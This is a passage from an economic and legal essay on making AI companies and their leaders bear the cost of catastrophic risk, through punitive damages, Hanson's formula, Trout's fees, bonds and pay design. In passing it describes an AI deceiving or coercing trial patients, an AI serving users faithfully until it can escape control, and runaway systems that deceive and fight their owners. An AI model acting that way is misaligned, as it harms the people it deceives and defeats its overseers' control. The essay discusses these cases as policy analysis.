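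The Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits in return for up to $6 billion, because the plan would have bound victims who had not agreed to give up their claims. Judges were still working out the consequences of that decision at a recent event, according to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*. The family later agreed to pay up to $6.5 billion over 15 years, most of a $7.4 billion settlement. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge refused to stop the sale of a mansion belonging to Richard Sackler, a former head of Purdue, and that the proceeds will go to the settlement.

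Victims recovered much more from the Sacklers than from most people responsible for slow harms, partly because a few identifiable owners still had the money. Even so, the family agreed to pay back less than it had withdrawn, and to do so much later, though taxes had taken a large part of the withdrawals. The guilty pleas came 12 years before the bankruptcy. A rule that froze withdrawals from the time of the pleas would have kept far more money recoverable, without waiting for a final count of the harm.

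### When nobody is left to collect

In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, calls some harms "practically non-compensable", including human extinction, the collapse of the legal system, and damage too large for any company or insurer to pay. In the first two cases, there would be no one left to sue or no court to hear the case, so the chance a in the formula falls to zero, and no forfeitable sum is large enough.

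Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's average gain is $50 billion. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of this costs $80 billion on average, not counting future generations. The gamble is attractive to the company, but it is bad for the world unless other people gain a good deal from the company's success.

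The people who run the company would die too, but this hardly changes their calculation. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of dying is an expected loss of $10 for each of them.

The incentive therefore has to take effect before the catastrophe. Lawyers and economists concerned about advanced AI have suggested charging companies before they start or after a near miss.

### Weil's punitive damages

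Ordinary damages compensate a victim for the harm suffered. Courts can add punitive damages, usually for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay for uninsurable harm that they risked but did not cause.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It fails to recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. Because the system did something its makers never intended, they could not have been sure that it would fail in such a limited way. Each patient's punitive damages S would be:

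S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the uninsurable harm that the company should have expected when it trained or released the system. CP is the patient's own loss, and CT is the total compensable loss that the company could expect to cause. EP measures how far precautions against this patient's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of that injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%. EA is the average of EP over all compensable injuries.

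Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, so that N is $80 billion, and a 10% chance of causing 200 patients $1 million of harm each. The expected compensable loss is 10% of $200 million, or $20 million. If all the injuries are equally related to the uninsurable risk, each patient receives $4 billion and the company owes $800 billion. Since the chance of owing this was 10%, the company's expected payment is $80 billion, which equals the expected harm from the extinction risk.

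Weil also suggests estimating the compensable loss from the harm that the system actually did, which is easier but sets the award too low. Dividing by $200 million gives each patient $400 million, so the company owes $80 billion. Since the near miss had only a 10% chance of happening, the company pays $8 billion on average, a tenth of what it should. Under the stricter version it would owe $800 billion, so that version gives the right incentive only to a company that could pay that much.

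The last part of the formula is meant to prevent gaming by setting the highest damages for injuries that a company can prevent only by making the system safer overall. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For instance, a developer could train the system never to deceive trial patients but leave its general tendency to deceive unchanged.

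US law is a serious obstacle to such punitive damages. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Even the smaller award in the example is 400 times the patient's loss. Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil replies that the usual economic reason for punitive damages is that ordinary damages deter too little, which can be true without malice. He thinks courts are unlikely to make the change on their own, but state legislatures could remove the malice or recklessness requirement.

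Near misses may also never happen. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that an AI system that understood its situation better might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil concedes that if the worst failures come without earlier warning, his scheme will deter them too little and other policies will be needed.

### Hanson's formula for runaway AI

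Robin Hanson, an economist, had earlier suggested a more mechanical rule. Hanson's *Foom Liability* concerns "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, slips out of its owners' control and kills everyone. Such a specific chain of events should have many near misses, Hanson argues, so the closer a company comes to it, the more it should pay. The damages D would be:

D = (M + H) × F^N

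H is the harm to victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. N is the number of the following eight conditions that helped cause the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owners, greatly changed values, fighting the owners for control, and stealing other people's property.

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 2. The owner of a system that does $100 million of harm would pay $110 million if none of the conditions applied, $880 million if three did and about $28 billion if all eight did. Because M is added to the harm, an incident that hurt almost nobody would still cost the owner about $160 million if four conditions applied. Victims would receive little more than D's ordinary part, and most of the rest would go to a much wider group. The owner would be liable even if it had been careful, and would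 need insurance.

Weil objects that several of the conditions are matters of degree and that nothing justifies giving them equal weight. A jury would still have to decide whether a system was "sort of" improving itself, so the formula limits its discretion less than it seems to. But lawmakers who wanted to write a rule into a pay contract would find Hanson's easier to adapt, because it can be calculated from what happened, while Weil's requires estimating the chance of something that did not happen.

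Both schemes rely on insurance to cover what companies cannot pay, but insurers can cover only so much. Weil puts the largest current policies at about $10 billion, while Trout assumes insurers could cover all or most of $20 billion. A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, suggests requiring the most ambitious AI companies to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two ways to provide more cover. AI companies could insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, or insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a disaster occurs. The bonds would not replace setting standards and checking companies.

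### Trout's fee before anything goes wrong

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes charging AI developers for risk without waiting for a near miss. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on experts' forecasts of the risk. If the experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. In the deterrence formula, the wait is zero and nobody has to trace the harm to its source. A manager with 1% of the company's shares would immediately bear about $1 million of the fee.

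A company that cannot afford the fee cannot train the model, so being judgment-proof no longer makes a dangerous project cheaper for it. This is the fee's main advantage over damages.

The scheme depends on honest forecasts, but the people who know the most work for the companies that pay under it. Trout would survey independent experts along with the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method pays extra for answers that are more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% say that a disaster is likely but the average prediction was 20%, those who said so earn extra.

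People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so each can expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common. This works only if most others are honest too. Trout would therefore make sure that most respondents had no stake in the result, ignore a developer's own forecast when setting its fee, and fine collusion heavily.

Trout criticises the old fees for nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to be careful in any other way. The AI scheme could repeat this mistake, because Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used for training, adjusted for efficiency. If experts forecast only by size, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one of the same size. The fee would reward safety work only if experts made a separate forecast for each developer.

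Trout doubts that Weil's damages would make companies more careful, because the signal would be noisy and a company might gain more by investing in a strong legal team than in safety. Weil answers that juries need only be right on average. This is reasonable for a large company facing many cases, but less so for a manager who could lose ten years' deferred pay because of one jury's estimate. Trout's fee is more predictable, but if most experts underestimate a danger, it will be too low everywhere at once.

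### What makes a good trigger

A trigger has to be something people can observe while the decision-maker still has money at stake. It should also be hard to avoid except by reducing the danger, and someone other than the company should judge whether it has occurred. The table compares some possible triggers.

| Trigger | When it comes | How a manager could avoid it without making anyone safer | Who usually judges |
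|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | After the harm, if at all | Withdraw the money first | A court |
| Proof that the company caused harm | Often many years later | Keep few records | A court |
| Injury or incident rate | Every year | Report fewer minor incidents | The company |
| Near miss | Within a few years | Hide it, or fix only the visible fault | An investigator, if one has access |
| Skipped safety test or audit | At once | Carry it out badly | An auditor |

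Skipped tests are the easiest to observe but the furthest from the harm, and a company can pass every required test and still be dangerous. Near misses are closer to the harm but harder to define. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes rules for events that cause "or easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. The definition of such an event might refer to the amount of damage, particular technical failures, the type of threat, or whether the event affected critical infrastructure.

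A trigger can also depend on whether the decision-maker was careless. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns show the average cost, including safety measures, if the company has to pay whenever the disaster happens, up to everything it owns.

| Safety measures | Their cost | Chance of disaster | Average cost to the company | Average cost to everyone |
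|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The company chooses basic measures. If a court would clear any company that had taken advanced measures, the company would choose those instead, because they would cost only $50 million in all. But a rule that cleared only companies with comprehensive measures would fail, because those cost $200 million, while basic measures cost $60 million on average. Ramakrishnan is right that judging carelessness improves the incentive, but on these figures it doesn't do so enough to make the company choose comprehensive measures. Judging carelessness would also make a manager's fixed bond a stronger deterrent.

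In the nuclear industry, outside inspectors can help get executives removed without proving that anyone has been harmed. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry-funded body that inspects plants and shares good practice. A jointly owned insurer requires its members to belong to the institute. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, it took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

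### When a penalty discourages reporting

The calculation for near misses assumes that 90% of them are discovered and traced to the choice that caused them. But managers who lose money over near misses have a reason to hide them. If only 20% were discovered and traced, the sum needed to deter the choice would rise from $6.7 million to about $30 million.

Suppose a near miss has already happened. A manager who reports it loses the $6.7 million, while one who conceals it has a 20% chance of being discovered and losing the same amount, for an average loss of about $1.3 million. To make reporting the better choice, the penalty for a hidden near miss would have to be more than $33 million, or the penalty for a reported one would have to be below $1.3 million.

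Ramakrishnan sees the same problem in liability law. A company that investigates its product's dangers creates evidence that the product caused harm and that the company knew about it, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI, because society depends on developers to discover many of the risks.

US pilots can report their mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. This encourages reporting but sacrifices some deterrence. A bond could work in a similar way, with the manager losing a small part of it for a near miss they report and all of it for one they conceal.

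Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm. Officers and directors could also be held personally liable after a catastrophe if they had not hired independent investigators. The second rule has the same weakness as every penalty imposed only after a catastrophe. Officers and directors could instead forfeit pay as soon as their company refuses to admit the investigators, because outsiders can see that refusal without an insider reporting it.

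## How are the leaders and researchers of AI companies paid?

The founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, already own nearly all of their wealth outright, so malus could not reduce it. Anthropic had to publish the details to list its shares on Nasdaq, where trading began on 19 November 2026.

### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven founders all still work there. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each holds 231 million to 244 million shares, or about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company. At the offer price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), each stake is worth $19 billion to $20 billion.

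Anthropic itemises pay for only two of its founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, checked the chief executive's figures against the filing.

| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | $654,167 |
| Share and option awards | about $13 million |
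| Security, travel and other benefits | $4,010,641 |
| Total | $17,958,298 |

The total is below the average for heads of S&P 500 companies, which was $22.8 million according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). But companies report share awards at their estimated value on the day of the grant. Gerut calculates that the awards in the table would be worth about $330 million if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion.

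In 2026 the company raised each sibling's salary to $1.4 million and granted each about 1.4 million options and 2.9 million restricted stock units. The units vest quarterly over several years, as long as the holder stays. At the offer price they are worth about $244 million, a large sum to lose by resigning but only about 1.2% of a founder's stake.

The reported conditions on these awards are the listing and continued employment, neither of which relates to safety. The items in the table account for almost all of Dario Amodei's pay, so any cash bonus or pension growth must be small. Any inside debt he holds must therefore be tiny compared with his shares.

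The US clawback rule for misstated accounts covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it does not cover options and stock units that vest with time. Nasdaq requires independent directors to set executives' pay, but exempts "controlled companies" such as Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

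Inside debt would matter little for Anthropic's lenders at present. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for chips. If Anthropic issued all of them and had no other debt, its debt would be about 2.8% of a market value of $1.5 trillion. A founder with $20 billion of shares would then need about $560 million of inside debt to reach a relative leverage ratio of 1.

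The notes pay 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom has protected itself through the interest rate, as Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to do. Because Anthropic has so little debt relative to its equity, the founders can shift little risk onto lenders, though they could still shift it onto outsiders.

### The pledge to give away 80%

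Each Anthropic founder has pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, traces the promise to an essay Dario Amodei published in January 2026. The pledged shares are worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when or to whom they will give.

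If the founders keep the promise, they have less financial reason to take risks. A founder with 240 million shares gains about $199 million when the price rises 1% from $83. One who expects to keep only a fifth of that gains about $40 million, so a penalty one-fifth as large would deter a risky choice made for that gain. This assumes that the founder does not care what happens to the donated shares. A founder who strongly wants the charities to have the money may want a higher share price just as much as one who wants to keep it.

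Donating shares would also reduce the founders' exposure to loss while leaving them with voting power. A founder needs to keep only 2% of the shares they held at the listing to retain a say in how the 50.1% of votes are cast. For the smallest stake, that is about 4.6 million shares, worth $383 million at the offer price. Dario Amodei can also vote shares that other people donate to two charity funds.

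Anthropic encourages its staff to give too. About half take part in a donation scheme in which the company matches longer-serving employees' shares three for one and newer employees' shares one for one. A long-serving employee who pledges $100,000 of shares directs $400,000 to charity. The company has also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half. All these gifts are worth more when the share price rises, so even employees who want nothing for themselves have a reason to want it higher.

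### When founders and staff can sell

Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the offering. Contracts called lock-ups temporarily prevent most of the others from selling. According to Canelakes, the founders must wait up to 365 days and most other holders up to 180, though both periods could end earlier, after Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results.

Staff and officers other than the founders could sell some shares much sooner. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the November version of the prospectus allowed this group to sell up to 316 million shares from the first day of trading, capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. At the offer price, 316 million shares are worth about $26 billion.

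The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares for $75 million eight days after trading began. Rao (2026), in *SEC Form 4*, disclosed that he had used options to buy them at about $1.30 each and sold them for roughly $90 to $92 each. He kept shares, units and options covering another 14.6 million shares. Selling about 5% of a holding is ordinary diversification, but a later malus could not take back that $75 million.

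### Musk's milestones and Altman's missing shares

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the AI business behind the Grok models. In the months before it listed in June 2026, it gave Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards. Both require the company to reach set market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other data centres in space. Gerut reports that the awards could be worth $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets every goal.

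Awards like these are more convex than ordinary shares. Suppose an executive will receive a million shares if the price, now $100, reaches $200. A safe plan would take the price to $120, and a risky one would take it to $200 or $20 with equal odds.

| | Safe plan | Risky plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One million ordinary shares | $120m | $110m |
| One million shares released at $200 | 0 | $100m |

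The risky plan is worse for shareholders, but it is the only one that pays the executive. Musk also owns very many ordinary shares, which would lose value if a gamble failed, so overall he has less incentive to gamble than the executive in the example.

Sam Altman, who runs ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, has no direct stake in the company. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver" of exposure through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. OpenAI's tax filing put his pay for 2023 at about $76,000.

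Altman now calls holding no shares a mistake. He told Vanity Fair that it had been "trust-destroying", because most people do not think about the world that way. Asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true", and described the job as the most interesting and impactful in the world.

A chief executive without shares gains little money from risk-shifting, but also loses little when the company's value falls. If Altman's main rewards are influence and interesting work, a board cannot put a figure on what he gains from a risky decision, so it is hard to work out how large a bond would deter him. He can still have a financial interest in OpenAI's decisions without owning its shares, because he has invested in companies that deal with it. For example, he was an investor in Reddit when OpenAI agreed to license the site's content in 2024.

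### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft, which sells AI products and owns a large stake in OpenAI, ties some of its leaders' pay to preventing harm from hacking. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email accounts that Microsoft hosted. A federal review board concluded in 2024 that the company could have prevented the breach. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on their progress on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's bonus would depend on security.

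Security determines a small share of their pay. If individual performance determined 30% of a bonus, security would determine 10% of it, and the bonus is much smaller than the share awards. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, and the cut equaled about 7% of that.

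No public evidence shows that the bonus made Microsoft's products safer. Microsoft also moved the equivalent of 34,000 engineers to security work and made security part of every employee's performance review, and either change probably mattered more than the bonus formula. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, using flaws that the company's first fix had not fully closed. That failure alone does not show that the bonus was useless.

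### What researchers earn

Researchers at the leading AI companies also receive much of their pay in equity, which typically vests over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That is about $44 million each, or about $17 million if the total includes the founders' shares. Individual holdings vary widely, because early employees received their shares when the company was worth far less.

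Competition for researchers has weakened the conditions on their shares. At start-ups, a new employee's first shares commonly vest only after a year. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in 2025 and then, according to the Journal, abolished it, partly so that new staff would take risks without fear of being fired before any shares vested.

Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. A rival willing to pay that much can easily replace the unvested equity a researcher forfeits by leaving, just as banks buy out a new recruit's deferred bonus. California law also voids most non-compete agreements.

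Anthropic created a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, and Rijo reports that they lose it if they join a competitor. The stock carries votes on a few matters but no right to any money, so losing it reduces their influence but not their wealth.

Staff could turn equity into cash before a stock-market listing. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of shares to investors at a $500 billion valuation. Caproasia, a financial news site, reports that Anthropic allowed a similar sale in February 2026 at a $380 billion valuation. Early sales keep employees from having all their savings in one company, but they also shorten the time during which a bad decision could cost them money. Bear Stearns and Lehman executives also took out most of their money through regular sales.

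### The revolt at OpenAI

A sale of this kind was pending in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Altman was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

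After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft promised to match their pay. At the time, employees held units that entitled them to a share of OpenAI's future profits, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy some of these units at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

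Suppose an employee had units worth $2 million at that price and planned to sell half. If the company fell apart, the employee would lose the $1 million from the sale, and the other half would be worth very little. Microsoft's offer protected the employee's future income, but Altman's return also protected the sale.

Money may not have been the main motive. Many employees trusted Altman or thought the company could not survive without him, and Ilya Sutskever, a founder who had voted to dismiss him, signed the letter too. But the employees the directors depended on stood to lose a great deal if the directors used their legal power to change the company's leadership. Equity gave the staff much the same financial interest as the investors in a dispute that the non-profit's mission was supposed to settle.

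### OpenAI's exit terms

OpenAI could also take equity back, and it used that threat to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Under the terms, anyone who refused could lose their vested units. Other documents allowed OpenAI to exclude former employees from share sales, which could leave them with units worth little because they couldn't sell them.

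Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. He also said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company then told former employees that it would not cancel their units and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

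The threat could silence people even though OpenAI never carried it out. A former researcher who warns the public about a danger usually makes no money from it, so the prospect of losing $2 million is a strong reason to keep quiet, even if the chance is small. Public criticism is easy to trace to one person, but harm from an AI system seldom is, so a company can enforce forfeiture more easily for speaking out than for causing damage.

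In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using employees' vested pay to prevent criticism over risks. The next month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its agreements with departing staff had restricted criticism, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

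## Could these designs bind the people who run and staff AI companies?

The notes Anthropic may issue to Broadcom are small compared with its other commitments. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and had an operating loss of $567 million.

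### Inside debt and computing contracts

If the commitments also count as debt, a founder with $20 billion of shares needs about $12 billion of inside debt to reach a relative leverage ratio of 1, compared with $560 million if only the notes count. The right figure is between the two, because a supplier whose customer fails can rent the computers to someone else and lose only the difference in price.

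Anthropic does not look close to default. It had $131 billion in cash before its listing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The offering closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold, and the company's own shares raised about $92 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic owes much of its computing bill however little its customers use, while many customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Some power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). If demand fell sharply, the suppliers could lose a great deal.

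Inside debt would make the founders more careful to avoid defaulting on the suppliers, but this could make the public less safe. Suppose a safety test would delay a new model and cost so much revenue that the company's chance of default rises from 1% to 3%. The test would also remove a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company. A manager with $500 million of inside debt, half of it recoverable in a default, loses $5 million on average from the delay and gains $250,000 from the avoided disaster, so the inside debt is a reason to skip the test. Anthropic wrote in its filing, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and a founder with a large pension from the company would feel that pressure personally.

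### What forfeiture would add for a founder

A founder with $20 billion of shares already loses nearly everything if the company fails, so a clause that cancels the shares after a bankruptcy adds almost nothing. But the founder can still gain by taking a small risk of ruin. Suppose an early release would raise the share price by 5%, earning the founder $1 billion, but add a 0.1% chance of a disaster that ruins the company. The founder's expected loss from that disaster is only $20 million.

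Forfeiture after a near miss could change the choice, since a near miss may hardly move the share price. On the earlier assumptions (a 20% higher chance of a near miss, 90% of near misses traced, and a two-year wait), a manager must stand to lose $6.7 million for every $1 million gained to be deterred. The founder would have to pledge $6.7 billion of shares, a third of the stake.

If the founder keeps the promise to give away 80% of the shares, a bond of about $1.3 billion would be enough, but it would have to come out of the $4 billion the founder means to keep. A founder who forfeited shares already promised to charity would lose only the choice of which charity gets the money.

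Money may also be the wrong thing to put at risk. Sam Altman has no OpenAI shares to pledge, and leaders who care more about influence than money could pledge their position instead. At Anthropic, for example, a founder could agree in advance to give up any say in the votes that the founders cast together, a say that no rival company could buy back for them.

### Researchers

Researchers have much less at stake than founders, but they also gain much less from a careless choice. To deter a researcher who would earn an extra $500,000 by rushing a model out, the researcher must stand to lose about $3.4 million. Share-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so a few years' awards would cover that.

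Shared responsibility is a bigger obstacle than the size of the stakes. If 20 people worked on the model and an investigator had a 5% chance of identifying the person at fault, the sum would rise from $3.4 million to about $60 million. Taking money from the whole team avoids the need to identify that person, but it also punishes those who objected.

A rival can also replace whatever a researcher forfeits by leaving, and AI companies have no equivalent of the UK banking rules on buy-outs. A contract could solve part of this by separating forfeiture for resigning from forfeiture for a safety failure, which companies usually combine. If researchers lost their deferred shares only for a safety failure, a rival would have nothing to replace when they moved. The rival could still promise to make up a later forfeiture, so the contract would have to forbid researchers from accepting such a promise.

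### Leaders would suffer too

Some people think AI leaders need no bond, because a global catastrophe would kill them and their families along with everyone else. This argument has some force, because nobody can insure against their own death in a catastrophe, and the threat of death deters them even if no court could trace the catastrophe to their decision. The rich may also pay more than most people to stay alive. For example, a founder who would give up $2 billion to remove a 1% chance of dying would refuse a $1 billion gain that raised that chance by more than 0.5 percentage points.

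But a 0.5% chance of killing 8 billion people is 40 million deaths on average. The founder weighs only their own life, and perhaps a few others, so they stop much later than the rest of the world would want. The argument also applies only to disasters that endanger the company's leaders. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals could kill hundreds of people without putting anyone at the AI company in danger.

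People facing the same danger also differ in how much of it they will accept. The economist Charles Jones showed this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with a model in which AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good. It values a year of life at six times a year's spending, and extra income matters less as people get richer. The number of years it chooses depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value.

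| Extra income loses its value | Years of AI | Rise in incomes | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Faster still | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

The rows correspond to coefficients of relative risk aversion of 1, 2 and 3, which are within the range economists commonly use. Jones also found that people would accept much more risk if AI could lengthen their lives. A leader with the risk aversion in the first row could share the downside fully and still take a risk that most people in the other rows would reject.

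Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, reports that Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. That belief has not stopped him from building AI. He may think the benefits justify the risk, but leaders who would prefer to stop may also continue because they expect their rivals to continue.

### When rivals will go ahead anyway

Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who held back on AI and robots until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing similarly. He thinks the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will take other steps to slow down only if the whole industry does.

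*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows why sharing the catastrophe does not help in such a race. Suppose two companies can each release a very powerful AI system. Going first costs 50. The system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case the company that went first wins 100. If it is unsafe, each company loses 1,000.

- A company that goes first gets 90 − 100 − 50, or −60 on average.
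- A company that lets its rival go first gets −100, because it bears the same danger and wins nothing.

Both companies would be better off if neither released anything, since each would then get 0. But a company that expects its rival to release gets −60 by going first and −100 by holding back. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, the figures would be −960 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 40. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change the choice because the company bears the same expected loss either way. A company that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to go first.

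Tan proposes making the leader deposit money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before release, and forfeit it for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But the model's equations treat the money as lost only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which requires a larger deposit. In the example, a deposit that the company loses only in a disaster must be at least 400, because the chance of losing it is one in ten. A deposit that the company is certain to lose for an uncertified release needs to be only 40, which is a personal bond of 0.4 for a manager with 1% of the company.

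Tan calculates that making companies wait as long as society would want requires a deposit of twice the total cost of the catastrophe, and accepts that nobody could post it. Smaller deposits still help. But a company might willingly forfeit its deposit if winning brought it enough power, so Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If the runner-up received 40% of the prize, going first would be worth −96 and waiting −64. A pay plan could imitate this by giving executives as many shares in their main rival as in their own company, but they would then have little reason to work hard for either, and competition authorities would probably object.

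### Cash for the people who assess risk

AI companies pay nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. An evaluator with $20 million of shares would lose $1 million by giving a warning that delayed a release and cut the share price by 5%. Some critics therefore want companies to pay risk evaluators only in cash.

Paying 30 evaluators $1 million a year each in cash instead of equity would cost $30 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate. But long-serving evaluators there would also have to sell the shares they already own, which most staff can do freely only once the lock-ups end.

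One objection is that a costly warning is more convincing, since an evaluator who gives up $1 million to raise the alarm probably means it. However, the same cost silences evaluators who are worried but not certain, so the company hears only about dangers that seem worth $1 million to report. If the company decided in advance how to respond to each level of risk, it would not need to judge the evaluator's sincerity. Such rules are hard to write, and a board that can ignore an inconvenient estimate will still look for reasons to do so.

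Another objection is that separate pay would mark evaluators as outsiders, whom colleagues might resent or ignore. This is a real drawback, though companies already pay lawyers and auditors differently from engineers and still get their advice. A more radical idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, then award a huge prize. This would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and if the company heeds a warning, there may be no proof that the warning was right.

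Paying evaluators in cash is worthwhile, but it does not change the incentives of the executives who decide what to do with the evaluations. Founders own too much of their companies for the form of their salary to matter.

### Making AI companies pay for one another's disasters

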